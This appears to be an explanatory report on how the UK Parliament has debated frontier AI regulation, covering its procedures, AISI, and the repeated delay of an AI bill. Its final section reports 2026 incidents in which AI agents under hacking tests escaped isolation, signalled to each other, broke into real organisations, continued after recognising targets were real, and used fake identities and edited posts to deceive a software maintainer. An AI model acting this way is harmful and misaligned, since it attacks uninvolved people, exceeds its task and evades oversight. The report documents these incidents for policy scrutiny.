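# The UK Parliament and the regulation of frontier AI: debates, proposals and the positions of MPs

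## How does Parliament oversee AI, and what rules apply to frontier developers today?

As of early December 2026, the United Kingdom had no law written specifically for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Parliament has debated since 2023 whether to pass one, both in the House of Commons, which has 650 elected Members of Parliament (MPs), and in the House of Lords, whose members (peers) are mostly appointed for life. Developers must follow general laws, such as those on data protection and equality, and a government body called the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests their newest models if they agree.

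"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most older AI does one job, such as filtering spam or reading number plates. A frontier model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and it can increasingly act as an agent, pursuing a goal on a computer for hours without further instruction. In September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, told MPs that AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the latest models were well above that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

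Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), so these firms are largely outside British jurisdiction. Chinese developers in particular release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall these models after release.

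### Bills and amendments

New legal duties on developers require an Act of Parliament, or regulations that ministers make under one. A bill becomes an Act once both Houses have agreed its text and the monarch has assented. In each House, members debate the bill's principle at second reading and then go through it clause by clause.

Most Acts begin as government bills, which ministers introduce. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and can usually count on its own MPs' votes, so its bills rarely fail. Labour has been in office since winning the July 2024 election, in which it took 411 of the 650 seats. The Conservatives won 121 and the Liberal Democrats 72. By-elections and defections have since changed these totals.

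A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister. The Commons normally gives these bills thirteen Fridays a session, and a few determined opponents can use up the time by talking. Hardly any become law without ministers' help. Members introduce them anyway because a bill puts a worked-out proposal on the record and obliges a minister to respond if it reaches a debate. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the 2026 bill to ban artificial superintelligence as the latest in a succession of private members' bills meant to curb or control AI.

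An amendment changes a bill that is already before Parliament, and it must fall within that bill's subject. For a backbencher (a member with no ministerial or party front-bench post), it is often the better route, since the government wants the bill to pass and has to deal with whatever members attach to it. No party has a majority in the Lords, so peers can defeat the government on an amendment, although the Commons can then reverse the change. According to another commentary on Mondaq, amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting essential services, included 64 from the government, 48 from Lord Holmes and three from Lord Tarassenko on legal powers for AISI.

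### Debates, questions and committees

Much of what Parliament has done about AI has taken place outside legislation. MPs hold debates in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room, on subjects put forward by MPs or public petitions. A minister must reply, but MPs cannot make decisions there. The Backbench Business Committee, a group of backbench MPs, allots time for debates on subjects that their colleagues propose. Some of these debates take place in the main chamber on a motion that MPs can vote on. If the motion passes, it records the opinion of the House but does not bind ministers.

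Prime Minister's Questions, held for half an hour on Wednesdays when the Commons sits, guarantees an issue attention but little more. On 9 September 2026 Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since July, about a report that the American developer Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Burnham agreed AI posed risks to national security, said it could also help keep the country safer, and invited MPs of all parties to join the discussion. These remarks did not establish whether AISI had the model.

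Ministers use written statements to put longer accounts on the record. Narayan's statement of 7 September set out in detail the government's view of a run of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments. Because it was written, no MP could question the minister as it was made. Members can also send written questions to a department, which usually replies in writing within days. In the Lords, *Artificial Intelligence* (Nagaraju and Ponsonby, 2026) covered whether these methods can keep up with the technology. Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked about a regular slot for questions on AI. Lord Ponsonby replied on 14 October that peers already had topical questions, urgent "private notice" questions and written ones, and that the Lords' procedure committee had no plans for a trial.

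Select committees carry out Parliament's sustained oversight of AI. These small cross-party groups, most of which monitor one government department, choose their own subjects, call witnesses, demand documents and publish reports. By convention, the government replies within about two months. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the Business Committee), which reported on frontier AI on 18 November 2026, has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. A report backed by members of all three parties carries more weight than a speech by one MP.

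Committees cannot make the government act. In October 2026 ministers responded to a report on digital government by accepting a strategy against dependence on single suppliers, but they declined to name the public bodies with poor data practices (Science and Technology Committee, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*, 2026). The chair responded by making a statement in Westminster Hall. After such a statement MPs question the chair, not a minister, as the Deputy Speaker reminded them in July (Beyond the Vote, *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, 2026).

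Committees also have little power over witnesses abroad. The Commons can in theory punish people who defy a summons, but it last fined anyone in 1666, and in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook declined to appear. Developers attend because refusing would look bad or because they want to be heard.

The chairs of the select committees form the Liaison Committee, which questions the Prime Minister at length a few times a year. Unlike Prime Minister's Questions, the format allows follow-up questions. At his first appearance as Prime Minister, on 30 November 2026, Burnham read out parts of a letter from AISI about AI companies using AI to build their next models, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The committee can draw out commitments but cannot enforce them.

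### The law that already applies

Successive governments have left AI to existing regulators, each applying the law in its own field. The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, and the Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law. Fines under either regime can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The Equality and Human Rights Commission oversees discrimination law, financial regulators cover AI in banks, and medical regulators cover AI in medical devices.

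Ministers have defended this as regulation at the point of use. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, meaning powers set out in an Act of Parliament. Clark, then a junior technology minister, answered that existing expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems where people use them (Clark, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This is a good argument because the same model raises different problems when it summarises medical notes than when it assesses loans, and a health regulator understands the medical problems far better than a new AI regulator would. An approach without a dedicated statute is also easier to adjust as the technology changes. Narayan made the general point in an April 2026 letter that technology companies operating in Britain are subject to laws that Parliament sets and independent regulators enforce (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Science,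 Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK's tech sovereignty approach*, 2026).

The difficulty lies in where those laws bite. Suppose that a bank uses a frontier model to help decide who gets a loan, and the model marks down applicants from one ethnic group. A rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim against the bank, and the financial and data protection regulators can investigate it. The developer that trained the model is much harder to reach. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the problem in a report in September 2026, and the commentary on Mondaq summarises what it found:

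- The Equality Act 2010 covers those who provide services to the public, and does not extend to dealings between businesses, so it may miss the developer altogether.
- The Human Rights Act 1998 binds public authorities only, while private companies do nearly all AI development.
- Strict liability for defective products, under which a victim need not prove negligence, covers AI only where it forms part of a physical product.
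- Developers can also use contract terms to exclude their liability for harm.

A developer that offers its own chatbot to the British public falls directly under data protection, equality and consumer law. But none of these laws requires it to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to tell the government that such a model exists, or to report that an AI agent has escaped from a test. A regulator of broadcasting or consumer contracts has no reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some everyday harms also have no clear regulator. Ofcom has indicated that misinformation and discriminatory content online are outside its remit unless they are criminal, and its position on AI chatbots is unclear.

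### The AI Security Institute

AISI is the government's main source of knowledge about frontier models. It began in 2023 under the Conservative Prime Minister Rishi Sunak as a taskforce with £100 million of public money, and became the AI Safety Institute around the time of Sunak's international summit at Bletchley Park that November. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle said its work would not change, but the department confirmed that it would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the confirmation and researchers' objections. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, and closer ties to defence and intelligence, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament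 (2025).

AISI staff examine models for abilities that could help an attacker, such as hacking or making chemical and biological weapons, and study whether people can keep control of systems that act on their own. Much of this testing happens before a model's public release. The developer gives AISI access, AISI looks for dangerous abilities and tries to defeat the safeguards, and the developer can fix the problems AISI finds. AISI also uses the results to inform ministers.

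All of this depends on the developers' consent. AISI is not a regulator and cannot demand access to a model, order a company to report an incident or stop a release. Another weakness, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is that nobody is obliged to act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's own.

Events in the autumn of 2026 tested the arrangement. According to the Cabinet Office, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. But when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it let only American organisations use the model, as AISI acknowledged in a letter published in September. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. On 12 October, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said that talks with the US government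 and the developers had preserved AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models, and that it was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The arrangement recovered through diplomacy, but a foreign government had apparently been able to interrupt it with a request, and Britain had no legal right to access that it could invoke in response.

Money has been less of a constraint. AISI's website gave its funding in 2025 as about £66 million a year. The Budget of October 2026 added £120 million, along with £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

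### Who runs AI policy since July 2026, and who checks them

Until the summer of 2026 one ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), held nearly all of this. Burnham abolished it on taking office. Under the government's own fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, its work went to three places:

| Department | What it took over |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, AISI |
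| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Science and innovation |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Online safety, telecoms, the Government Digital Service |

A second official release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, places AISI in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This new body combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the Prime Minister, and also houses an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance.

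The better evidence suggests that the Cabinet Office is responsible for AI regulation, though press accounts have differed. When the Business Committee asked about the government's approach to AI regulation, Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September from the Cabinet Office, which had also issued the statement of 7 September. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* put AI regulation in the business department. The fact sheet leaves room for confusion because it does not mention AI regulation by name. Narayan's job adds to the confusion, since a letter from the science committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) addresses him as a minister in both departments.

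Cyber security policy went to the culture department, which separated it from AI security for the first time, The Record noted. That department therefore sponsors the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, although AISI belongs to another. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that the break-up was a mistake because DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies, and three departments with wider briefs would find it harder to coordinate. The government argued that the functions belonged where they could have the most direct effect. Coordination did weaken at first. In September Burnham abolished the Cabinet committee on digital and technology matters, a group of ministers that takes decisions for the whole government, without replacing it. On 30 November the Prime Minister announced a new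 committee for AI and said that he would chair it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The Commons had to rearrange its committees to match. A change to its standing orders, on the agenda for 14 September, gave the renamed Business Committee the job of scrutinising the enlarged business department. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) explained that Onwurah's committee, which had scrutinised DSIT, became the Science and Technology Committee, with a formal remit over only the Government Office for Science. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, observes that MPs will not agree to change standing orders without the government's support while it has a Commons majority.

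Neither committee's formal remit covers the Cabinet Office, which is now responsible for AISI and AI strategy. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee customarily examines that department. In practice, the Business Committee, under its Labour chair Liam Byrne, has taken the lead on frontier AI. It opened a long-term inquiry in October 2026 and took evidence from developers, AISI and senior officials on the first day.

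## Why has no law on frontier AI been passed since ministers first took up the question in 2023?

No law has been passed because no government has yet put a frontier AI bill before Parliament. Conservative ministers decided in 2023 that it was too early to legislate. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised a law, but in office it repeatedly postponed the legislation and left it out of the legislative programme announced in May 2026.

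### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the Conservative Technology Secretary, published a white paper (a formal statement of government policy) on AI. Ministers had favoured leaving AI to existing regulators since 2018, but the question had become much more prominent after OpenAI released ChatGPT four months earlier. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), Donelan kept to the existing policy and asked regulators to apply five principles in their own fields:

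- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision or outcome

The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to place a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to them when parliamentary time allowed, but said they would drop the idea if the principles worked without it. They never introduced the duty. They also decided against creating a new AI regulator. Donelan wrote that legislating too early would risk placing undue burdens on businesses, and the government argued that rigid requirements would make it harder to respond as the technology changed.

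The white paper left open what to do about general-purpose models, which no single regulator oversees. Ministers recognised the difficulty but thought it premature to act, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Some members of both Houses objected at once. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems were safe, so that the burden did not fall only on users who had been harmed. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired a Lords inquiry into AI, called the policy "toothless exhortation" and a complete failure to regulate development in areas without a regulator.

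### Bletchley Park and the case for waiting

Sunak, the Prime Minister, soon began to pay more attention to the gravest risks. In May 2023 he discussed them with the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and in June he announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. In a speech shortly before the summit, he said that only the developers of frontier models were testing them, and that the country should not rely on developers "marking their own homework". But he said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He wanted the state to learn to test the models before it legislated.

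The difficulty of defining which models a law on frontier AI should cover was a good practical reason for caution. The European Union, which was finishing its AI Act at the time, proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations used in training, which only a handful of models exceeded. Developers have since improved their models by having them do more computation while they answer, which a training threshold does not measure. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that lawmakers would have to keep adjusting such a threshold and combine it with other tests, such as whether a model has particularly dangerous abilities.

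However, Sunak's argument could justify delay indefinitely, because models keep changing and the government's understanding is always likely to lag behind them. It was also weaker against some laws than others. For example, Parliament could have given the new AI Safety Institute a right to examine models without first deciding what standards they should meet.

The declaration on the risks of frontier AI agreed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had 29 signatories, including the United States, China and the EU. Governments and developers also agreed to work together on testing, but neither agreement was legally binding. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called for binding requirements and mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" who warned of threats to national security and then refused to hurry.

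By February 2024 the parties differed mainly on timing. In its response to the white paper consultation, the government said it expected all jurisdictions eventually to want mandatory rules for the most capable general-purpose systems, but that the existing approach was enough for now. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, replied that moving slowly also carried considerable risks, because other countries might set the terms of regulation and businesses would be unsure of the rules.

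### Committees that wanted different things

Parliament was divided over whether the government was doing too little about catastrophic risk. In February 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and concluded that ministers were focusing too much on a narrow view of AI safety. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated. It wanted ministers to spend more effort on the economic opportunities and on nearer dangers such as cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. Otherwise, it argued, Britain would lose influence and depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. It asked the government to explore building its own British model.

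Yet the committee called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. Its members thought catastrophe unlikely but could not rule it out, and noted that it might come without early warning. They also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies gain undue influence over the rules that apply to them. This is a serious problem for any frontier AI law, because ministers would need technical help from the few companies they meant to regulate, and expensive requirements could shield those companies from smaller rivals. However, the peers were judging the models of early 2024, and how urgent the dangers are depends on what the models can do.

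In August 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged ministers to put a narrowly focused AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech, the monarch's announcement of the government's legislative programme, but the speech contained no such bill. The committee was more cautious in its final report before the 2024 election, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. It endorsed relying on existing regulators but told the next government to be ready to legislate if any of them turned out to lack the necessary powers. It called the £10 million announced for those regulators "clearly insufficient" and complained that some developers had reportedly not given the AI Safety Institute access to their models.

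### What Labour promised

Labour went into the 2024 election with a more definite plan. In February 2024 Kyle said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Labour's manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This pledge was much narrower than the EU's AI Act, which covers many uses of AI as well as the models.

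The wording became vaguer once Labour was in office. On 17 July 2024 the King announced that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to impose duties on companies building the strongest AI models. The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the names of planned bills, such as the Employment Rights Bill, in brackets after the relevant sentences. No bill is named after the sentence on AI. The speech included more than 35 bills, but on AI the government "stopped short of proposing any specific laws", according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024).

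According to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), Kyle, now Technology Secretary, said on 26 July that the government remained committed to AI legislation. In November he said a bill would come within the next year. One of its main purposes, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, was to make companies honour their voluntary agreements to submit frontier models for government testing before release. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had made such agreements in November 2023. For them, the bill would mainly have made binding what they had already accepted in principle.

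There was talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024, but none appeared. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has proposed his own AI bill, complained about this in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*.

### How the bill slipped in 2025

The government's priorities became clearer in January 2025, when it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the technology investor Matt Clifford's programme for building and adopting AI. Ministers accepted almost all of its 50 recommendations. Keir Starmer, the Prime Minister, wrote in introducing it that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". On 29 January, Kyle (2025) sent Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, the first full International AI Safety Report. Britain had commissioned the report, the work of 100 experts, after the Bletchley summit. Kyle's letter to Onwurah began with the plan for growth and did not mention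 the promised bill.

At the Paris AI summit on 10 and 11 February, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The British government said this was because the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Days later Kyle renamed AISI and presented the change as part of the government's plan for growth. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have wanted to match the language of their American allies, since Donald Trump had become President in January and the phrase "AI safety" had become unpopular with some conservatives. On 27 February Starmer stood beside Trump to announce an economic agreement on AI and other advanced technologies. He said that "instead of over-regulating these new technologies, we're seizing the opportunities they offer", according to Kennedys' *The Artificial Intelligence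 Regulation Bill*.

At about the same time, The Guardian reported that ministers had expected to publish the bill by the end of 2024 but now planned to wait until at least the summer, to align with the Trump administration. The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote in *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) that the bill might not come at all. A Labour source had told The Guardian that the bill was "properly in the background", according to Computing's *IT Essentials*. Onwurah, herself a Labour MP, warned publicly that the delay might reflect an effort to move closer to Washington.

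### The copyright dispute

Meanwhile ministers were losing votes in the Lords over a different question about AI. Developers train their models on large amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. In December 2024 the government consulted on letting them use such work for training unless the owner had opted out. Writers, musicians and artists objected that they would have to police the use of their own work, often without knowing who had copied it. Earlier that year the Lords Communications and Digital Committee had told ministers that they could not "sit on [their] hands", and had asked for a way for rights holders to check whether developers had trained models on their work.

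The Data (Use and Access) Bill mainly concerned how organisations share and use data. It was not meant to regulate AI, but its subject was close enough for peers to propose amendments on AI training. Led by Baroness Kidron, a film director and crossbench peer (one who belongs to no party), the Lords voted to require AI developers to disclose which copyright works they had used. The government used its Commons majority to remove the requirement, and the bill went back and forth between the Houses. The Lords revived the demand in different forms through May and June 2025, then gave way after ministers agreed to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects.

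The debates took up little of a parliamentary session that lasted almost two years. The greater burden probably fell on the department, because the ministers and officials who were supposed to prepare the AI bill were also responsible for the data bill. The dispute over copyright also widened the planned AI bill, which had been a short one on testing a few companies' models. By July 2025, after the data bill had become law, Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025) reported that a new and more comprehensive AI bill was expected. Ministers were now considering legislation that would deal with copyright as well as safety, so the bill depended on settling an argument that the government was losing.

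Ministers did not settle the copyright dispute. In March 2026 they abandoned their preferred approach. A minister later told peers that the proposals had lacked the support of the creative industries, the technology industry and the House of Lords, according to the Lords record for 16 July 2026. On 8 July Liz Kendall, by then Technology Secretary, told MPs that copyright policy was on "pause" while the government looked at transparency, the labelling of AI-generated work, digital copies of people's faces and voices, and payment for smaller creators (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026).

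### From a comprehensive bill to none

Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, when Starmer moved him to the business department. Labour was then facing growing criticism for failing to deliver binding AI regulation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. Over the following months, ministers gradually stopped promising a bill. On 17 November, a minister answering a question in the Lords declined to confirm the timing of "any such Bill", saying that governments do not speculate about legislation in future sessions (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). On 3 December, Kendall told MPs not to expect an overarching AI bill in the next session. She preferred legislation on specific problems such as protecting children online (Hersey, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*, 2025).

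The official explanation was now much like the Conservatives' in 2023. In a written answer on 23 February 2026, Narayan repeated the case for regulating most AI at the point of use and said the government would act if evidence showed that more was needed. But Narayan offered no legislation for the models of a handful of companies, which Labour's manifesto had been about. Lord Holmes pointed out in March that the government itself had indicated that primary legislation was needed on frontier AI, copyright and chatbots, and on the AI Growth Lab, a scheme for testing AI products under relaxed rules.

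The King opened a new session of Parliament on 13 May 2026 without mentioning AI, and the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) contains no AI bill. Ministers can still introduce bills that are not in the speech, but the omission showed that an AI bill was not a priority. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) described the omission as notable in a programme full of other digital measures.

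*The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (UK government, 2026) does mention AI in its notes on the Regulating for Growth Bill. This bill would let ministers temporarily relax or suspend existing laws so that companies could test new products, including AI, in controlled trials known as sandboxes. If a trial succeeded, ministers could make the change permanent. The bill would also strengthen the duty on regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive to consider economic growth. The government denied that this was deregulation and promised safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. In support of the bill, it stated that nearly a third of the leaders of British AI start-ups were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital. That is a reason to simplify the rules for companies that build products with AI, but it has little bearing on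 whether OpenAI or Google should have to submit a new model for testing. Industry groups welcomed the sandboxes but said that businesses still lacked clarity about wider AI rules, according to *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026).

Starmer was already in danger of losing office on the day of the speech, and The Week's *What's in the King's Speech?* (2026) reported that commentators thought a new Prime Minister might change the programme. When Burnham took over in July, ministers had not announced that any frontier AI bill was in preparation. Because the session had only begun in May, another King's Speech was unlikely before late 2027, according to the legal commentary on Mondaq.

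### Which explanation fits the record?

Growth is the reason ministers gave most often. Donelan cited it in 2023, Starmer in 2025, and in March 2026 Kendall told peers that using science and technology to grow the economy was her "absolute first priority", according to the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). But Labour wanted growth just as much in 2024, when it promised binding rules, so growth alone does not explain why the party changed course. Ritchie and colleagues also doubt that growth and binding rules conflict very much. They expect most of the economic benefit of AI to come from people using it, in which case light requirements on a few developers should do little harm to growth. Their more serious worry is that Britain is a small market, and developers might withhold their products rather than comply with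 rules they do not face elsewhere. Kyle seemed to share this worry. He remarked that he was dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the entire British state, and that this called for "a sense of humility" and the kind of statecraft normally reserved for other countries.

American pressure, or the anticipation of it, may well have delayed the bill, but it is a less convincing explanation for why Labour dropped it. The evidence that Britain held back to please the United States is mainly timing and unnamed sources. The reported delay, the refusal to sign in Paris, the renaming of AISI and Starmer's visit to Washington all happened in or around February 2025. But the government had already avoided committing to a bill in the King's Speech of July 2024, four months before Trump's election, and ministers were still talking about a comprehensive bill in the summer of 2025, when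 Trump had been in office for half a year.

The dispute over copyright helps to explain the decision in December 2025. It could not have caused the original delay, because the AI bill had missed its first deadline months before the Lords and Commons began sending the data bill back and forth. Any broad AI bill would have given peers another chance to attach their copyright amendments, and the government had not settled its own policy on copyright. A short bill on testing would have carried some of the same risk, though ministers could have kept its scope narrow enough to exclude most copyright amendments.

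Sunak's main argument for not legislating was uncertainty about what to regulate, and that uncertainty continued under Labour. Labour first planned a law covering a few developers, then a comprehensive bill, and then separate measures on particular harms. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that as late as October 2026 ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. This uncertainty is a good explanation for the lack of a general AI law, but not for the lack of the law Labour first proposed, because Kyle had described that law's central requirement in February 2024 and the leading companies had already agreed to something close to it.

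Ministers have also blamed the pace of Parliament. Kendall told MPs in July 2026 that law-making on technology was "probably unacceptably slow", citing the Online Safety Act, which had taken eight years from the first idea and was still not fully in force. Yet over the same period Parliament passed new laws on intimate deepfakes, which the government treated as urgent. With its large majority, the Labour government could have found time for a short bill on frontier AI if it had wanted one.

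The main reason is probably that ministers saw little immediate harm in waiting. AISI was already testing leading models with the developers' agreement, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised it for moving as quickly as a start-up. A bill would have taken political effort and might have annoyed both Washington and the companies. The government already had most of the access that a bill would have secured. This reasoning depended on developers continuing to cooperate and on nothing going badly wrong. On 16 July 2026 Lord Holmes asked again for an AI bill, and the minister replied that the government would look for gaps in the law and "act if we need to".

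## What happened in the summer of 2026 that changed the debate?

On 16 July 2026, the day Lord Holmes received that answer, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. By 5 August Anthropic, AISI and Meta had each reported something similar. All the incidents happened during tests of models' hacking ability, and in each one the models acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Ministers had seen little immediate harm in waiting to legislate, and MPs who disagreed could now cite specific events.

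### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. Developers use such tests to find out how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. An existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), they found a way to leave messages for one another and got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws. They then searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test. At Hugging Face they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network.

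The difficulty of the test seems to have been an important cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Many agents continued for days after they had found the right answer because, according to their written reasoning, they expected the scoring system to also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

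Some agents reasoned that the activity was unethical and did not take part. Another stopped because it did not appear to have permission to attack Hugging Face, then carried on when a different agent posted "GO". OpenAI concluded that its models too readily accepted instructions from other agents.

OpenAI had run the tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. It also had automated monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. Staff had missed earlier warning signs too. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July OpenAI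 repaired the system that the agents had misused and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were communicating again.

Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion on their systems before OpenAI contacted them, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first notice. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and paused part of the training of its newest models.

### Anthropic and Meta

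After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs and found six, from three separate incidents, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic on 30 July 2026, explained that the company had given the models a fictional scenario and asked them to break into another machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told them that this was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, had left the internet open.

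The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, eventually recognised in its reasoning that it had reached a real company, but continued the attack. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. It put harmful software online, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An internal research model stopped when it found that its target was real. Anthropic found it somewhat encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledged that three isolated incidents could not establish a trend.

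Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked whether the test machines could reach the internet, and nobody was watching the tests as they ran. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend). That is a reasonable account of the models that mistook real systems for simulated ones, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the company was real.

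Meta confirmed its own incident on 5 August, after the news site The Information reported it. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model, which was also taking a hacking test, broke into a company that Meta did not name. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) quoted Irregular, which had also run this test, as saying the cause was the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had disclosed. The two companies' incidents therefore show that a mistake by one contractor could expose several developers at once, but they are not independent evidence of how often containment fails.

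Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, was surprised the developers had not monitored their models in real time. US Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) sent Meta a long list of questions, including whether it had told any federal agency.

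### AISI's own incident

AISI's incident was awkward for the government because it relied on AISI to understand these risks. AISI had asked agents to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

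In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

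To see everything the models could do, AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the agents had not escaped. It had not told them to leave real people alone, and it had no monitoring designed to follow the test in progress. Its general security systems detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI published its findings on 4 August, according to the law firm Lowenstein.

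Faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible in some runs, which may have pushed the agents towards extreme measures. But agents also went beyond their task in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI could not tell how far the agents had treated the people they contacted as real in their reasoning, or how likely they would be to behave this way outside a test. It also admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved.

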